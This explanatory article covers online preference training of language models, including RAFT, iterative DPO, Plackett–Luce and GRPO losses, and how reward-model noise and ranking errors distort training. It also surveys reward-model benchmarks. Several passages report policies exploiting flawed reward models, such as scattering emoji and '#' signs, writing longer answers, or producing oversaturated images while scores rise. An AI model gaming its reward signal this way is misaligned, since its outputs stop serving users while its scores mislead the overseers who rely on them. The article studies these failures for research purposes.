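# Training language models online on candidates ranked by a reward model, and when reward-model noise makes the ranking unreliable

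## Sampling, scoring and training in a loop

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then fine-tune it on example conversations so that it follows instructions. In the next stage, preference alignment, they adjust its answers using judgments about which of two answers is better. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their verdicts, and the language model learns to give answers that the second model scores highly.

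In one common variant, the language model writes several answers to each prompt and the scoring model ranks them. Training shifts the language model toward the top-ranked answers, and the cycle repeats with the updated model. Developers choose how many answers, K, to sample per prompt. A larger K gives more answers to choose from but requires the scoring model to make finer distinctions.

### The policy, the reference model and the reward model

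A language model assigns a probability π(y | x) to each possible answer y to a prompt x. Researchers call the model under training the *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning. Two answers sampled from the same policy for the same prompt usually differ, and a setting called temperature controls how much they vary. The *reference model*, π₀, is a frozen copy of the policy from before preference training. Training penalises the policy for moving far from the reference model.

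The *reward model* takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. Developers usually build one from a language model by replacing its last layer, which predicts the next word, with a layer that outputs a single number. *G-Core* (2025), a paper on training software, also describes generative reward models, which produce the score as text, sometimes after writing out their reasoning.

The training data for a reward model are pairs: for one prompt, an answer that a judge chose and an answer that the judge rejected. Getting from pairs to scores takes an assumption about how verdicts depend on quality, and the usual one comes from a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. In the Bradley–Terry model every answer has a hidden quality r\*, and the probability that a judge prefers answer a to answer b is

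$$P(a \succ b \mid x) = \frac{e^{r^*(x,a)}}{e^{r^*(x,a)}+e^{r^*(x,b)}} = \sigma\big(r^*(x,a)-r^*(x,b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Under the Bradley–Terry model, two responses of equal quality each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A quality lead of 1 raises the better response's chance to 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95%. Training fits the reward model r by minimising the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ is the logistic function, which makes the recorded verdicts as probable as possible.

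The formula depends only on the difference between two answers' scores. A reward model could add 100 to every score on some prompt and fit the data just as well, so comparing scores across prompts means little. For this reason *RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023), an early version of the loop, mainly ranked answers against other answers to the same prompt. The formula also implies that judgments on close pairs are nearly random. When the better answer scores 0.2 higher, a judge picks it only 55% of the time, so a single label on such a pair gives the reward model very little information.

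With a reward model in hand, the policy's task is to raise its expected score without straying too far from the reference model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and β sets how heavily the objective penalizes that movement. The exact solution multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), a published recipe for the whole loop, set β to 0.1. At that value, a score lead of 0.1 would multiply an answer's odds against a rival by 2.7, and a lead of 1 by about 22,000. No real training run reaches this solution, but the objective still greatly magnifies small differences in score, whether or not they are real.

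### One round

The *RLHF Workflow* recipe is a convenient example because its models, data and code are public. Its developers started from Meta's open model LLaMA-3-8B, fine-tuned it on instructions, and ran the loop three times.

1. They drew 20,000 prompts from a pool of 60,000.
2. The current policy wrote K answers to each prompt, half of them at temperature 1.0 and half at 0.7, for variety. (The paper gives K as 8 when it describes the method and as 16 when it counts the data.)
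3. The reward model scored each answer separately. This takes K evaluations per prompt, whereas a judge that compares answers two at a time would need up to K(K−1)/2, or 120 for a list of 16.
4. They sorted the answers by score, kept the highest as the chosen answer and the lowest as the rejected one, and dropped the prompt if the two were identical.
5. They updated the policy with direct preference optimization (DPO), a loss that raises the probability of chosen answers relative to rejected ones, measured against the reference model. The training set held the pairs from all rounds so far.
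6. The updated policy became the sampler for the next round.

The reference model in step 5 stayed the same throughout. Some other versions of the loop replace it each round with the latest policy. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) argue in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* that this changes the goal to something like plain maximisation of the reward, with nothing tying the policy to its starting point.

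After three rounds, the model had a length-corrected score of 31.3% on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model compares answers with those of a fixed opponent. Ordinary DPO on a fixed dataset reached 22.5%, and the fine-tuned starting model scored 10.2%. Dong and colleagues report that they could push the AlpacaEval score to 44.84, but the model's results on academic tests then dropped significantly.

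### Why sample from the current policy

*Offline* training uses a fixed dataset of pairs collected in advance, often from other language models, and includes no feedback on the policy's own answers. In *online* training, the answers come from the current policy or a recent version of it.

Offline training takes less compute and is simpler, but the main argument against it is that its data doesn't match what the policy would write. In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) distinguish a gap that exists at the start, because another model wrote the dataset, from one that opens during training as the policy changes. Dong and colleagues cite a measurement of the second gap from Anthropic's early RLHF work, where the average ratio between an answer's probability under the trained policy and under the starting model exceeded e²⁵, roughly 72 billion.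 A dataset gathered beforehand is unlikely to cover answers that the starting model would almost never have written.

Guo and colleagues had human raters compare online and offline DPO on three tasks. On summaries of Reddit posts, the raters preferred the online model in 63.74% of cases and the offline model in 7.69%, with the rest ties. On a test of helpfulness, they preferred the online model in 58.60% of cases and the offline model in 20.20%. Part of these large margins may come from the source of the labels rather than from training online, because a large language model labelled the online data while people labelled the offline data.

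Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) removed that confound in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. They trained a large preference model to stand in for true human preference and used it to label the data. They trained the offline policy directly on those labels and the online policy against a smaller preference model fitted to the same labels, with the same loss for both. At equal KL divergence from the starting model, the online policies generally did better on all four datasets, and their best results were higher.

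The obvious explanations did not hold up well. Tang and colleagues saved everything the online run had generated, shuffled it, and trained an offline policy on it. This made coverage identical, yet performance barely improved on three of the four datasets. On the fourth, a set of chatbot comparisons, the shuffled data nearly closed the gap between offline and online training. Training offline on answers from the finished, much better policy also failed to close the gap. It seems to matter that the samples change along with the policy, though they need not match it exactly, since a small amount of shuffling did no harm. This is reassuring for recipes like the one in *RLHF Workflow*, which refreshes the answers only once every 20,000 prompts.

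### Frozen and retrained reward models

Online sampling does not fully remove the mismatch. The reward model learned from answers that an earlier model wrote, but it has to score the policy's new ones. *RLHF Workflow* used one frozen reward model for all three rounds. Tang and colleagues found that the accuracy of such a reward model fell as the policy drifted away from the reward model's training data.

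Developers can instead retrain the reward model between rounds. Judges compare new answers from the latest policy, developers refit the reward model to those comparisons, the policy trains against the new scores, and the cycle repeats. Anthropic and Meta have both reported gains from collecting feedback repeatedly in this way. It is expensive because each round needs new judgments from people or a substitute for them.

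Retraining may not fully restore the judge either. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) describes an experiment that optimised a policy for 350 steps against a judge standing in for an expert, then collected new feedback and updated the judge. The updated judge generally agreed with the expert less than it had before any optimisation. But the experiment updated the judge through examples and instructions in its prompt, and retraining its weights on many new comparisons might do better.

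### Where the method came from

Selecting answers by score is older than the training loop. In *best-of-n* selection, a language model writes n answers to a user's question, a reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. Dong and colleagues trace this method to two OpenAI papers from 2021, one on answering questions with a web browser and one on school mathematics problems. The method doesn't change the language model, so all the sampling and scoring must be repeated for every question. Researchers still study it, for instance in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026).

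RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning) moved the selection into training. In each round, the policy generated K answers to each of 2,048 prompts, and RAFT kept only the answer that the reward model scored highest for each prompt. Ordinary fine-tuning on these answers brought the policy closer to its own best-of-K behaviour, and the next round sampled from the improved policy.

DPO brought rejected answers into the training loop. Xiong and colleagues developed a theory of preference learning with a KL penalty and derived an iterative form of DPO from it. Guo and colleagues sampled two answers per prompt at every training step and used a language model to pick the better one. *RLHF Workflow* later sampled more answers per prompt and ranked them with a reward model.

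In *SAIL*, Ding, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) objected that such methods overlook how the policy and the reward depend on each other. The policy's answers become the data for learning the reward, which in turn shapes the policy. They wrote the two problems as one nested optimisation and used the mathematics behind DPO to reduce it to a single objective. Its gradient has an extra term for how the policy's parameters affect which answers it generates. Guo and colleagues had deliberately dropped that term and treated sampled answers as fixed data. In *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) pointed out that the SAIL objective may not be strongly concave, which makes convergence hard to guarantee, and added a further KL penalty to fix this.

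### Ways for a ranking to go wrong

All of these methods depend on a ranking that may be wrong. *Reward-model noise* is any difference between the reward model's score and an answer's true quality. It is *random* when it varies from answer to answer without a pattern, so that some answers score too high and others too low. It is *systematic* when it follows some feature of the answer, as when the reward model gives longer answers higher scores regardless of their content.

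Length is the standard case. Dong and colleagues found that the correlation between score and length among answers to the same prompt averaged 0.19 for UltraRM-13B, an open reward model, and 0.06 for their own reward model. The policy trained with their reward model still wrote much longer answers than the model it started from.

The RAFT experiments suggest that systematic errors in a reward model can do far more damage than random ones. When Dong and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every score, training with K = 32 stayed fairly close to its normal course. This was a mild test, since the added noise was smaller than the real differences between answers to the same prompt. Those differences had a standard deviation of about 1.5, estimated from the reported averages for the best of 8 and the best of 32 answers by assuming roughly normal scores. In an earlier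 run, the reward model gave high scores to answers containing emoji and the # sign, and the policy soon collapsed into scattering both at random through its text. Random errors partly cancel over thousands of prompts, but a systematic error rewards the same features every time, so the next round's samples contain more of them.

A *near-tie* is a pair of candidates whose true quality differs by little compared with the reward model's error. In *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026), a reward model scored 3,854 lists of five answers, and 11.52% of the lists contained two exactly equal scores. Rounding explains these ties, because the model used a low-precision number format in which values near the median score of 14.56 are 0.0625 apart. The answers in each list came from sources chosen to differ in quality, the weakest a model with 1.5 billion parameters and the best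 a model with 14 billion. Answers from a single policy would presumably have closer scores.

A *top-rank error* occurs when the reward model ranks a candidate first even though another is clearly better. RAFT fine-tunes only on the top-ranked candidate for each prompt, so ranking the others correctly does not make up for this error.

Increasing K, the number of answers sampled per prompt, produces more comparisons: 2 answers give 1, 8 give 28, and 32 give 496. The best of 32 answers is also likely to be better than the best of 8, if the reward model can identify it. Dong and colleagues advised using the largest K that the computing budget permits, and their average test score rose from 2.180 at K = 8 to 2.251 at 16 and 2.329 at 32. But those scores came from the same reward model that had selected the training data. When people compared the K = 32 and K = 8 models on 100 prompts, they preferred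 the K = 32 model 40 times and the K = 8 model 24 times, with 36 ties, a difference that could plausibly be due to chance. Whether a larger K improves training or only adds wrong comparisons depends on how often and where reward models mis-rank answers, and on how those errors affect training.

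## Turning a ranking of candidates into a training signal

The damage from a ranking error depends on the loss function, which converts the reward model's scores into changes to the policy. Some losses use only the top answer, while others use the whole order or the scores themselves. Suppose the policy writes four answers to a prompt, A, B, C and D, and the reward model scores them 3.1, 2.9, 0.4 and −1.0. A and B are nearly tied, assuming the reward model's typical error is well above 0.2. C and D are clearly worse.

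### The DPO loss

DPO starts from the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The rescaling constant Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, which makes it impractical to compute. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, got around this by solving the equation for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=g(x,y)+\beta\log Z(x),\qquad g(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}.$$

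The quantity g is the *implicit score*. It is positive when the policy gives an answer more probability than the reference model does, and negative when it gives less. The other term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one reward from another. The probability that a judge prefers the chosen answer y_w to the rejected answer y_l becomes σ(g(y_w) − g(y_l)), and the DPO loss is the negative logarithm of that probability:

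$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(g(x,y_w)-g(x,y_l)\big).$$

The derivative of this loss is −σ(g(y_l) − g(y_w)) with respect to the chosen answer's implicit score and +σ(g(y_l) − g(y_w)) with respect to the rejected answer's. Training moves against the derivative, so it pushes the chosen answer's score up and the rejected answer's down. At the start, the policy equals the reference model, so every implicit score is zero and the derivatives are −0.5 and +0.5. Once the chosen answer's implicit score is 2 higher than the rejected answer's, they shrink to −0.12 and +0.12.

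This automatic weighting keeps training stable. When Rafailov and colleagues raised the probability of chosen answers and lowered that of rejected ones without it, the model degenerated, and one of its summaries of a Reddit post was little more than the word "when" repeated. But the weighting also amplifies labelling mistakes. If the policy already gives the better answer an implicit lead of 2, a correct label on that pair has a weight of 0.12 and a wrong label has a weight of 0.88, about seven times as much.

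The reward model's scores determine which answer in each pair is the chosen one, but they don't appear in the DPO loss, so the size of the gap is lost. A against D, with a gap of 4.1, produces the same initial gradient as A against B, with a gap of 0.2. DPO's derivation assumes that a judge's verdicts vary according to the Bradley-Terry model. Such a judge would prefer A to D 98% of the time but A to B only 55% of the time. Averaged over many verdicts, the initial push on A would be 0.48 from the pair with D and 0.05 from the pair with B. Sorting by score makes it 0.5 in both cases, so the near-tie counts ten times as much as it should.

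### From a pair to a full list

The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to a ranking of K answers. It describes the ranking as a series of choices: the judge picks the best of all K answers, then the best of those remaining, and so on until one is left. At each stage an answer's chance of selection is proportional to the exponential of its reward. Substituting implicit scores for rewards cancels Z(x) at every stage, as before. With the answers numbered from first place to last, the loss is

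$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PL}}=-\sum_{i=1}^{K-1}\log\frac{e^{g(x,y_i)}}{\sum_{j=i}^{K}e^{g(x,y_j)}}.$$

With K = 2 there is a single stage, and its term is

$$-\log\frac{e^{g(x,y_1)}}{e^{g(x,y_1)}+e^{g(x,y_2)}}=-\log\sigma\big(g(x,y_1)-g(x,y_2)\big),$$

which is the DPO loss. For longer lists, Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, point out that the K − 1 stages carry more information than any one pair from the same list. They also build a version of the loss that tolerates some wrong rankings.

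The derivative for each answer has two parts. An answer gets −1 for the stage at which the ranking selects it, plus its predicted chance of selection at every stage where it was available. When all implicit scores are equal, those chances are 1/4, 1/3 and 1/2 at the three stages of a four-answer list. The derivatives are then:

- A: −1 + 1/4 = −0.75
- B: −1 + 1/4 + 1/3 = −0.42
- C: −1 + 1/4 + 1/3 + 1/2 = +0.08
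- D: 1/4 + 1/3 + 1/2 = +1.08

They sum to zero, apart from rounding. D has no −1 because it never wins a stage against a competitor.

The loss therefore acts most strongly on the answer in last place, and the imbalance grows with K. In a list of 16, the first answer's derivative is −0.94 and the last answer's is +2.38, and the loss pushes all of the top ten answers up. So at the start of training, the loss pushes down a good answer mistakenly ranked last more strongly than it pushes up a bad answer mistakenly ranked first. This balance changes as the implicit scores move apart.

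### Five uses of the same ranking

Developers can use the four scores in at least five ways. The paper *DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes training methods by the coefficient each one puts on the gradient of an answer's log-probability, which makes them easier to compare. The table gives the equivalent numbers at the start of training, leaving out the constant β in the DPO-based losses. A negative number still means that training pushes the answer's log-probability up. Sizes can be compared only within a row, because each method has its own learning rate.

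| Use of the ranking | A (3.1) | B (2.9) | C (0.4) | D (−1.0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune on the best only | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best-vs-worst pair | −0.50 | 0 | 0 | +0.50 |
| All six pairs, summed | −1.50 | −0.50 | +0.50 | +1.50 |
| Full list (Plackett–Luce) | −0.75 | −0.42 | +0.08 | +1.08 |
| Centred and scaled scores (GRPO) | −1.02 | −0.90 | +0.55 | +1.36 |

Fine-tuning on the best answer, as RAFT does, uses B, C and D only to establish that A is the best, even though each took as much compute to generate and score as A did. *Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2025) derives a loss that also starts from the single best answer but contrasts it with the others. This loss amounts to the first stage of the Plackett–Luce loss and gives gradients of −0.75 for A and +0.25 for each of the others. The paper's extension to the top k answers stops after k stages. With k = 2, it leaves C and D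 unordered, which would suit a reward model that can pick out good answers but cannot rank bad ones.

*RLHF Workflow* uses the best-vs-worst pair, a choice Tang and Feng describe as common in academic work. This discards B and C and keeps the comparison with the widest score gap, which should usually be the easiest for the reward model to get right.

Training on all pairs keeps the full order. OpenAI converted rankings into pairs this way when it trained InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. Rafailov and colleagues did the same in an experiment on film reviews, sampling four continuations for each of 25,000 openings and forming six pairs from each set, for a total of 150,000. A sentiment classifier defined true quality in that experiment, so none of the labels were wrong. With a fallible reward model, the six pairs are not independent evidence, because misjudging one candidate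 can make all three pairs that contain it wrong. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* makes a related point: a product of pairwise probabilities is a composite likelihood, which ignores how the comparisons within a ranking depend on each other, whereas Plackett–Luce gives the probability of the whole ranking.

The full-list loss also uses only the order of the scores, so it gives A nearly twice the push that B gets, although the reward model scored them almost equally. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* instead weights comparisons by how many places apart two answers are. That weighting alone still treats A and B, whose scores differ by 0.2, the same as B and C, whose scores differ by 2.5, because both pairs are one place apart. To handle near-ties, the paper's experiments kept only rankings in which neighbouring scores were far enough apart.

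Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, is the only one of the five that uses the scores themselves. Older reinforcement learning methods trained a second network, about as large as the policy, to estimate how well the policy would normally do on a prompt. GRPO uses the average score of the K answers for this purpose, which saves memory. It subtracts that average from each score and divides by the standard deviation of the group:

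$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_K)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_K)}.$$

The result is the *advantage*, which applies to every token in the answer. In the example, the mean is 1.35 and the standard deviation is 1.72, so A's advantage is 1.02 and B's is 0.90. A positive advantage makes an answer more likely, so the table reverses the signs. GRPO keeps the relative sizes of the gaps between scores but discards their absolute level and spread. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per question. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO often uses far more samples per prompt than other methods because an answer's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the other answers to the same prompt.

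### What the ranking errors do

Suppose first that B is slightly better than A, so the reward model has the top two in the wrong order. Under the full-list loss, A receives −0.75 and B receives −0.42, whereas the correct order would give the reverse. The loss still pushes both answers up, and the error only changes how the push is divided between them. The same is true of the summed pairs. Fine-tuning on the best answer uses A instead of B, which loses almost nothing because A is nearly as good. The best-vs-worst pair has A instead of B as the chosen answer, and D is still the rejected one. In GRPO, the two advantages are swapped, which changes each by about 0.12.

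This is impossible when A and B are the only candidates. DPO then trains on that pair alone, and a wrong label reverses the whole gradient: the worse answer gets −0.5 and the better one +0.5. If random errors flip 45% of such labels, the average push is 0.05 in the right direction, so most of the training on these pairs is wasted. DPO trains at full strength on a systematic bias in the reward model, such as higher scores for the longer of two equally good answers.

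An error at the top rank is more serious. If the reward model places D first and leaves the others in order, D's derivative under the full-list loss changes from +1.08 to −0.75. The others each drop one place. A's derivative becomes −0.42, and C gets the strongest downward push at +1.08. B, a good answer, now gets a slight downward push of +0.08. Fine-tuning on the best only would train the policy on D, the worst answer in the list. The best-vs-worst method would choose D and reject C, which reverses their true order. The all-pairs method would reverse three of its six comparisons.

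In GRPO, the effect of a wrong score depends on the size of the error. If the reward model gave D a 4.0, D's advantage would be 1.05, C's would be −1.65, and A and B would keep small positive advantages of 0.37 and 0.22. If it gave D only 0.5, D's advantage would still be negative.

### Dividing by the group's spread

GRPO handles the near-tie between A and B well because C and D make the group's standard deviation large. When all the answers in a group are about equally good, dividing by the standard deviation magnifies the small differences between them. Scores of 2.01, 2.00, 2.00 and 1.99 have a standard deviation of 0.0071, so the advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. (Some implementations divide by K − 1 when they compute the variance, as *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) does, which makes the extremes ±1.22.) A difference of 0.02, which is almost certainly noise, moves the policy as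 much as a difference of 2 or 20 would. Rounding alone can also produce a large advantage. The low-precision reward model described earlier had steps of 0.0625, and if one answer in four scored a single step higher than the other three, its advantage would be 1.73.

With two candidates, dividing by the standard deviation always makes GRPO's advantages +1 and −1, unless the scores are equal. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that the advantages depend only on the sign of the score difference. Two-candidate GRPO therefore ignores the size of the gap, as DPO does.

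The problem is worse for reward models than for automatic checkers that mark an answer right or wrong. With eight answers and marks of 0 or 1, the smallest possible nonzero standard deviation is 0.33 and the largest is 0.5, so the scaling varies by a factor of at most 1.51. Scores on a finer scale can have a much smaller nonzero standard deviation. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a study of language models that recommend products or other items, used the share of people who had named an item as its reward. One vote out of 40 could then produce the same advantage as a unanimous vote. In one run with this reward, the policy's KL divergence rose from 0.6 to 47. But another model trained normally once the method also controlled the length of its lists, and scaling within each group even helped in that case. The paper therefore presents the 40-fold amplification as a worst case.

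Dividing by the group's standard deviation also magnifies systematic errors. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) trained language-model agents with a small bonus for predicting what they would observe next. When every attempt in a group failed at the main task, the attempts differed almost only in this bonus, so the division made it as large as an ordinary training signal. Making the bonus ten times smaller did not help, because the standard deviation shrank too, and training collapsed at every setting. A reward model's slight preference for long answers would presumably be magnified in the same way on prompts where the candidates are otherwise equal.

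Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, call the effect an *illusory advantage*. They blame it for failures in training image generators, where scores kept rising while the images became unnaturally dark or oversaturated. *Pref-GRPO* replaces each score with a win rate, the share of the other candidates that an image beats when a model compares them in pairs. They report a gain of 5.84 percentage points on their own benchmark.

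Win rates may not remove the amplification, though. Four candidates in a consistent order always have win rates of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and GRPO turns these into advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, however close the candidates are in quality. The gain more likely comes from more reliable judgments, since Wang and colleagues argue that comparing two similar images directly is more reliable than scoring each alone.

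Another option is to subtract the mean and skip the division, as in Dr. GRPO, from *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025). The advantages in the near-identical group then stay at 0.01, 0, 0 and −0.01, while A's in the original example is 1.75. Skipping the division also changes how much weight each prompt gets. For right-or-wrong rewards, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that GRPO weights an improvement on a prompt by 1/√(p(1−p)), where p is the policy's success rate. Under GRPO, a prompt that the policy gets right 1% of the time therefore has five times the weight of one that it gets right half the time. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* considers losing this extra weight a drawback, because rare successes on hard questions can be valuable training data.

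The division also interferes with the cancelling of random errors. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) studied policies that predict the probability of a random yes-or-no event. Without the division, the average advantage over many outcomes was proportional to the correct advantage. With the division, each outcome was weighted by a spread that depended on that outcome, and the policy learned to be overconfident.

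### Why a correctly ordered pair can still train badly

Even with a perfect ranking, training can make the chosen answer less likely. The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' implicit scores, so it can fall while both answers lose probability, as long as the rejected one loses more. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this *likelihood displacement* in *Unintentional Unalignment*. The lost probability goes to other answers. This does little harm if they are about as good as the chosen one, but they can be much worse.

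The cause is that all answers share the same network parameters. Let u be the gradient of the chosen answer's log-probability with respect to those parameters and v the same gradient for the rejected answer. A small DPO step moves the parameters in the direction u − v. To a first approximation this changes the two log-probabilities by amounts proportional to

$$\Delta\log\pi(y_w)\propto\|u\|^2-u\cdot v,\qquad \Delta\log\pi(y_l)\propto u\cdot v-\|v\|^2.$$

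*Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) derives conditions of this form for when each answer's probability rises or falls. If u and v are unrelated, u·v is near zero, so the chosen answer becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely. If the answers are alike, u·v is large, and both can become less likely. For example, if u has length 1, v has length 2 and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8, then u·v is 1.6. The chosen answer changes by −0.6 and the rejected one by −2.4, so both fall even though the gap between them widens by 1.8, which lowers the loss.

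Razin and colleagues showed the effect by running DPO on a single prompt, which gave the model a statement to agree or disagree with in one word. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 and that of "Yes" rose sharply. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but other spellings of "yes" gained that probability, so the change did no harm.

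For longer answers, they derived a similarity measure from the model's internal representations, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. To compute it, they added up the model's internal vectors over each answer, took the inner product of the two sums, and subtracted the squared length of the chosen answer's sum, much like u·v − ‖u‖² above. They sorted a public preference dataset by this score and trained separate models on subsets of 512 pairs. The chosen answers' probability fell more on subsets with higher scores and rose on the least similar pairs. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict the outcome.

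Of Razin and colleagues' experiments, the one on refusals is closest to an online loop. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused 74.4% of a set of unsafe prompts, sampled two answers to each prompt from it, and trained it with DPO to prefer refusals, but its refusal rate fell to 33.4%. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, and they used a small reward model to choose the preferred one. Choosing at random in those pairs gave similar results, so wrong labels did not cause the drop. When they trained on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, the refusal rate no longer fell. Adding ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred answers also prevented the drop, though filtering the data raised the refusal rate more.

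This was a narrow task with unusually similar pairs. Razin and colleagues acknowledge that DPO works well for general instruction-following, which suggests that displacement is often harmless there. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that one gradient step on an isolated pair raised the chosen answer's probability, and that problems began when the effects of many pairs accumulated and interacted through answers with similar meanings. This is consistent with the one-word experiments, which used closely related words and many steps. Researchers still treat the problem as open. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) describes DPO as tending to drive the probabilities of both answers toward zero and looks for losses that avoid this.

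Two candidates can be close in quality without being similar in wording, and vice versa. If A and B are equally good but worded completely differently, a DPO pair made from them has a doubtful label but little risk of displacement. If A and D are the same solution to a mathematics problem except for one wrong step, the label is reliable but the risk of displacement is high. Developers therefore can't tell from the score gap whether a pair is safe to train on.

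Fine-tuning on the best answer alone avoids the mechanism because there is no rejected answer to push down, but GRPO does not avoid it. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) found that pushing down wrong answers often left the correct ones barely more likely than before, or less likely. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) studied agents that use search tools and traced the same problem to the wrong answers' close resemblance to the right ones and to their low probability under the policy, which increases their share of the gradient.

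## Measurements of how reward models mis-rank

Under most of these losses, swapping two good answers does little harm, but putting a bad answer first can reverse the training signal. Researchers estimate how often reward models make such mistakes with benchmarks, sets of prompts with answers whose correct order is already known. An early standard, *RewardBench* (2024), has about 3,000 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, and a reward model passes when it scores the better one higher. Some pairs differ greatly in quality. In one subset of 100 prompts, the better answers came from GPT-4 Turbo, which had a 97.70% win rate on AlpacaEval, and the worse ones from Alpaca 7B, which had a 26.46% win rate. In an online loop, one policy writes all the candidates, so they are rarely that easy to rank.

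### Picking the best of four

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test that resembles a candidate list with K = 4. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them from real users' conversations. Apart from 102 prompts that test ties, each has one good answer and three bad ones, and the reward model passes only if it ranks the good one first, so every failure is a top-rank error. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

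The labels are based mostly on checks rather than taste. Small programs test whether an answer obeys an instruction such as avoiding the letter u. Two language models must agree on whether an answer is factually accurate, and the researchers verified every mathematics item by hand. In the "focus" category, the bad answers respond to a slightly altered prompt, so they don't properly answer the original. The table shows, for four of the tested models, the percentage of prompts on which each model ranked the good answer first.

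| Model | Factuality (475 prompts) | Precise instructions (160) | Mathematics (183) | Safety (450) | Focus (495) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.6 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 96.7 | 98.4 |
| LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b | 87.2 | 54.4 | 72.7 | 91.3 | 96.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, as a judge | 75.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 88.1 | 80.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 73.7 | 40.3 | 70.5 | 94.2 | 93.2 |

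The model in the top row had the highest overall average, 84.1. It almost never preferred an off-topic answer, but it put a wrong answer first on a third of the precise-instruction prompts and on more than a fifth of the mathematics prompts. The precise-instruction category has only 160 prompts, so the model's score there has a margin of error of about 7 points either way, and its lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro in that category could be due to chance. The scores date from 2025, and newer language models may judge better.

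Leading models scored 20 or more points lower on this benchmark than on RewardBench. Part of the drop occurs because the good answer must outscore three others instead of one. A reward model that is right on 95% of independent comparisons gets three in a row right only 86% of the time. If the comparisons were independent, a score of 66.3% on lists of four would correspond to about 87% accuracy per comparison. The real per-comparison accuracy is probably somewhat lower, since the three comparisons share the same good answer and tend to succeed or fail together.

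### Comparison with human judgment

Most everyday requests have no checkable right answer, and people often disagree about which of two answers is better. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) collected answers from 14 language models to 3,197 real user prompts and had GPT-4 grade them on a five-point scale. It used the grades to make more than 18,000 pairs, as well as lists with one winner and at least two losers. It left out the easiest comparisons, which were pairs whose grades differed by 2.5 or more.

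On helpfulness, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best judge, getting 83.8% of pairs and 70.5% of lists right. Eurus-RM-7B, the best of the models that output a single score, got 81.8% and 67.9%. Across the 19 models tested, accuracy was 17.5 points lower on lists than on pairs. A drop of roughly this size is expected because a list requires more correct comparisons. Two independent comparisons at 81.8% accuracy would both be correct 67% of the time.

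Zhou and colleagues also asked three people to judge 200 sampled pairs without allowing ties. Their choices matched GPT-4's labels 75.4% of the time on helpfulness and 78.0% on harmlessness, close to the 70–80% that Zhou and colleagues describe as the usual limit for agreement on preference labels. The best models matched the labels more often than people did, but this does not make them better judges. If a model matches the labels 83.8% of the time and people match them 75.4% of the time, the model could agree with people on 59% to 92% of pairs, depending on how often both disagree with GPT-4 on the same pairs. GPT-4o had the best overall score, but it may have benefited from having the same developer as GPT-4 and probably some of the same preferences.

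Rankings of reward models also change from one benchmark to another. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scored higher than the smaller Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B on RewardBench 2 (75.8 to 73.1), but lower on the helpfulness lists in RMB (47.2% to 62.7%). Developers therefore can't determine a reward model's error rate on a particular set of prompts from a leaderboard alone.

### Close answers

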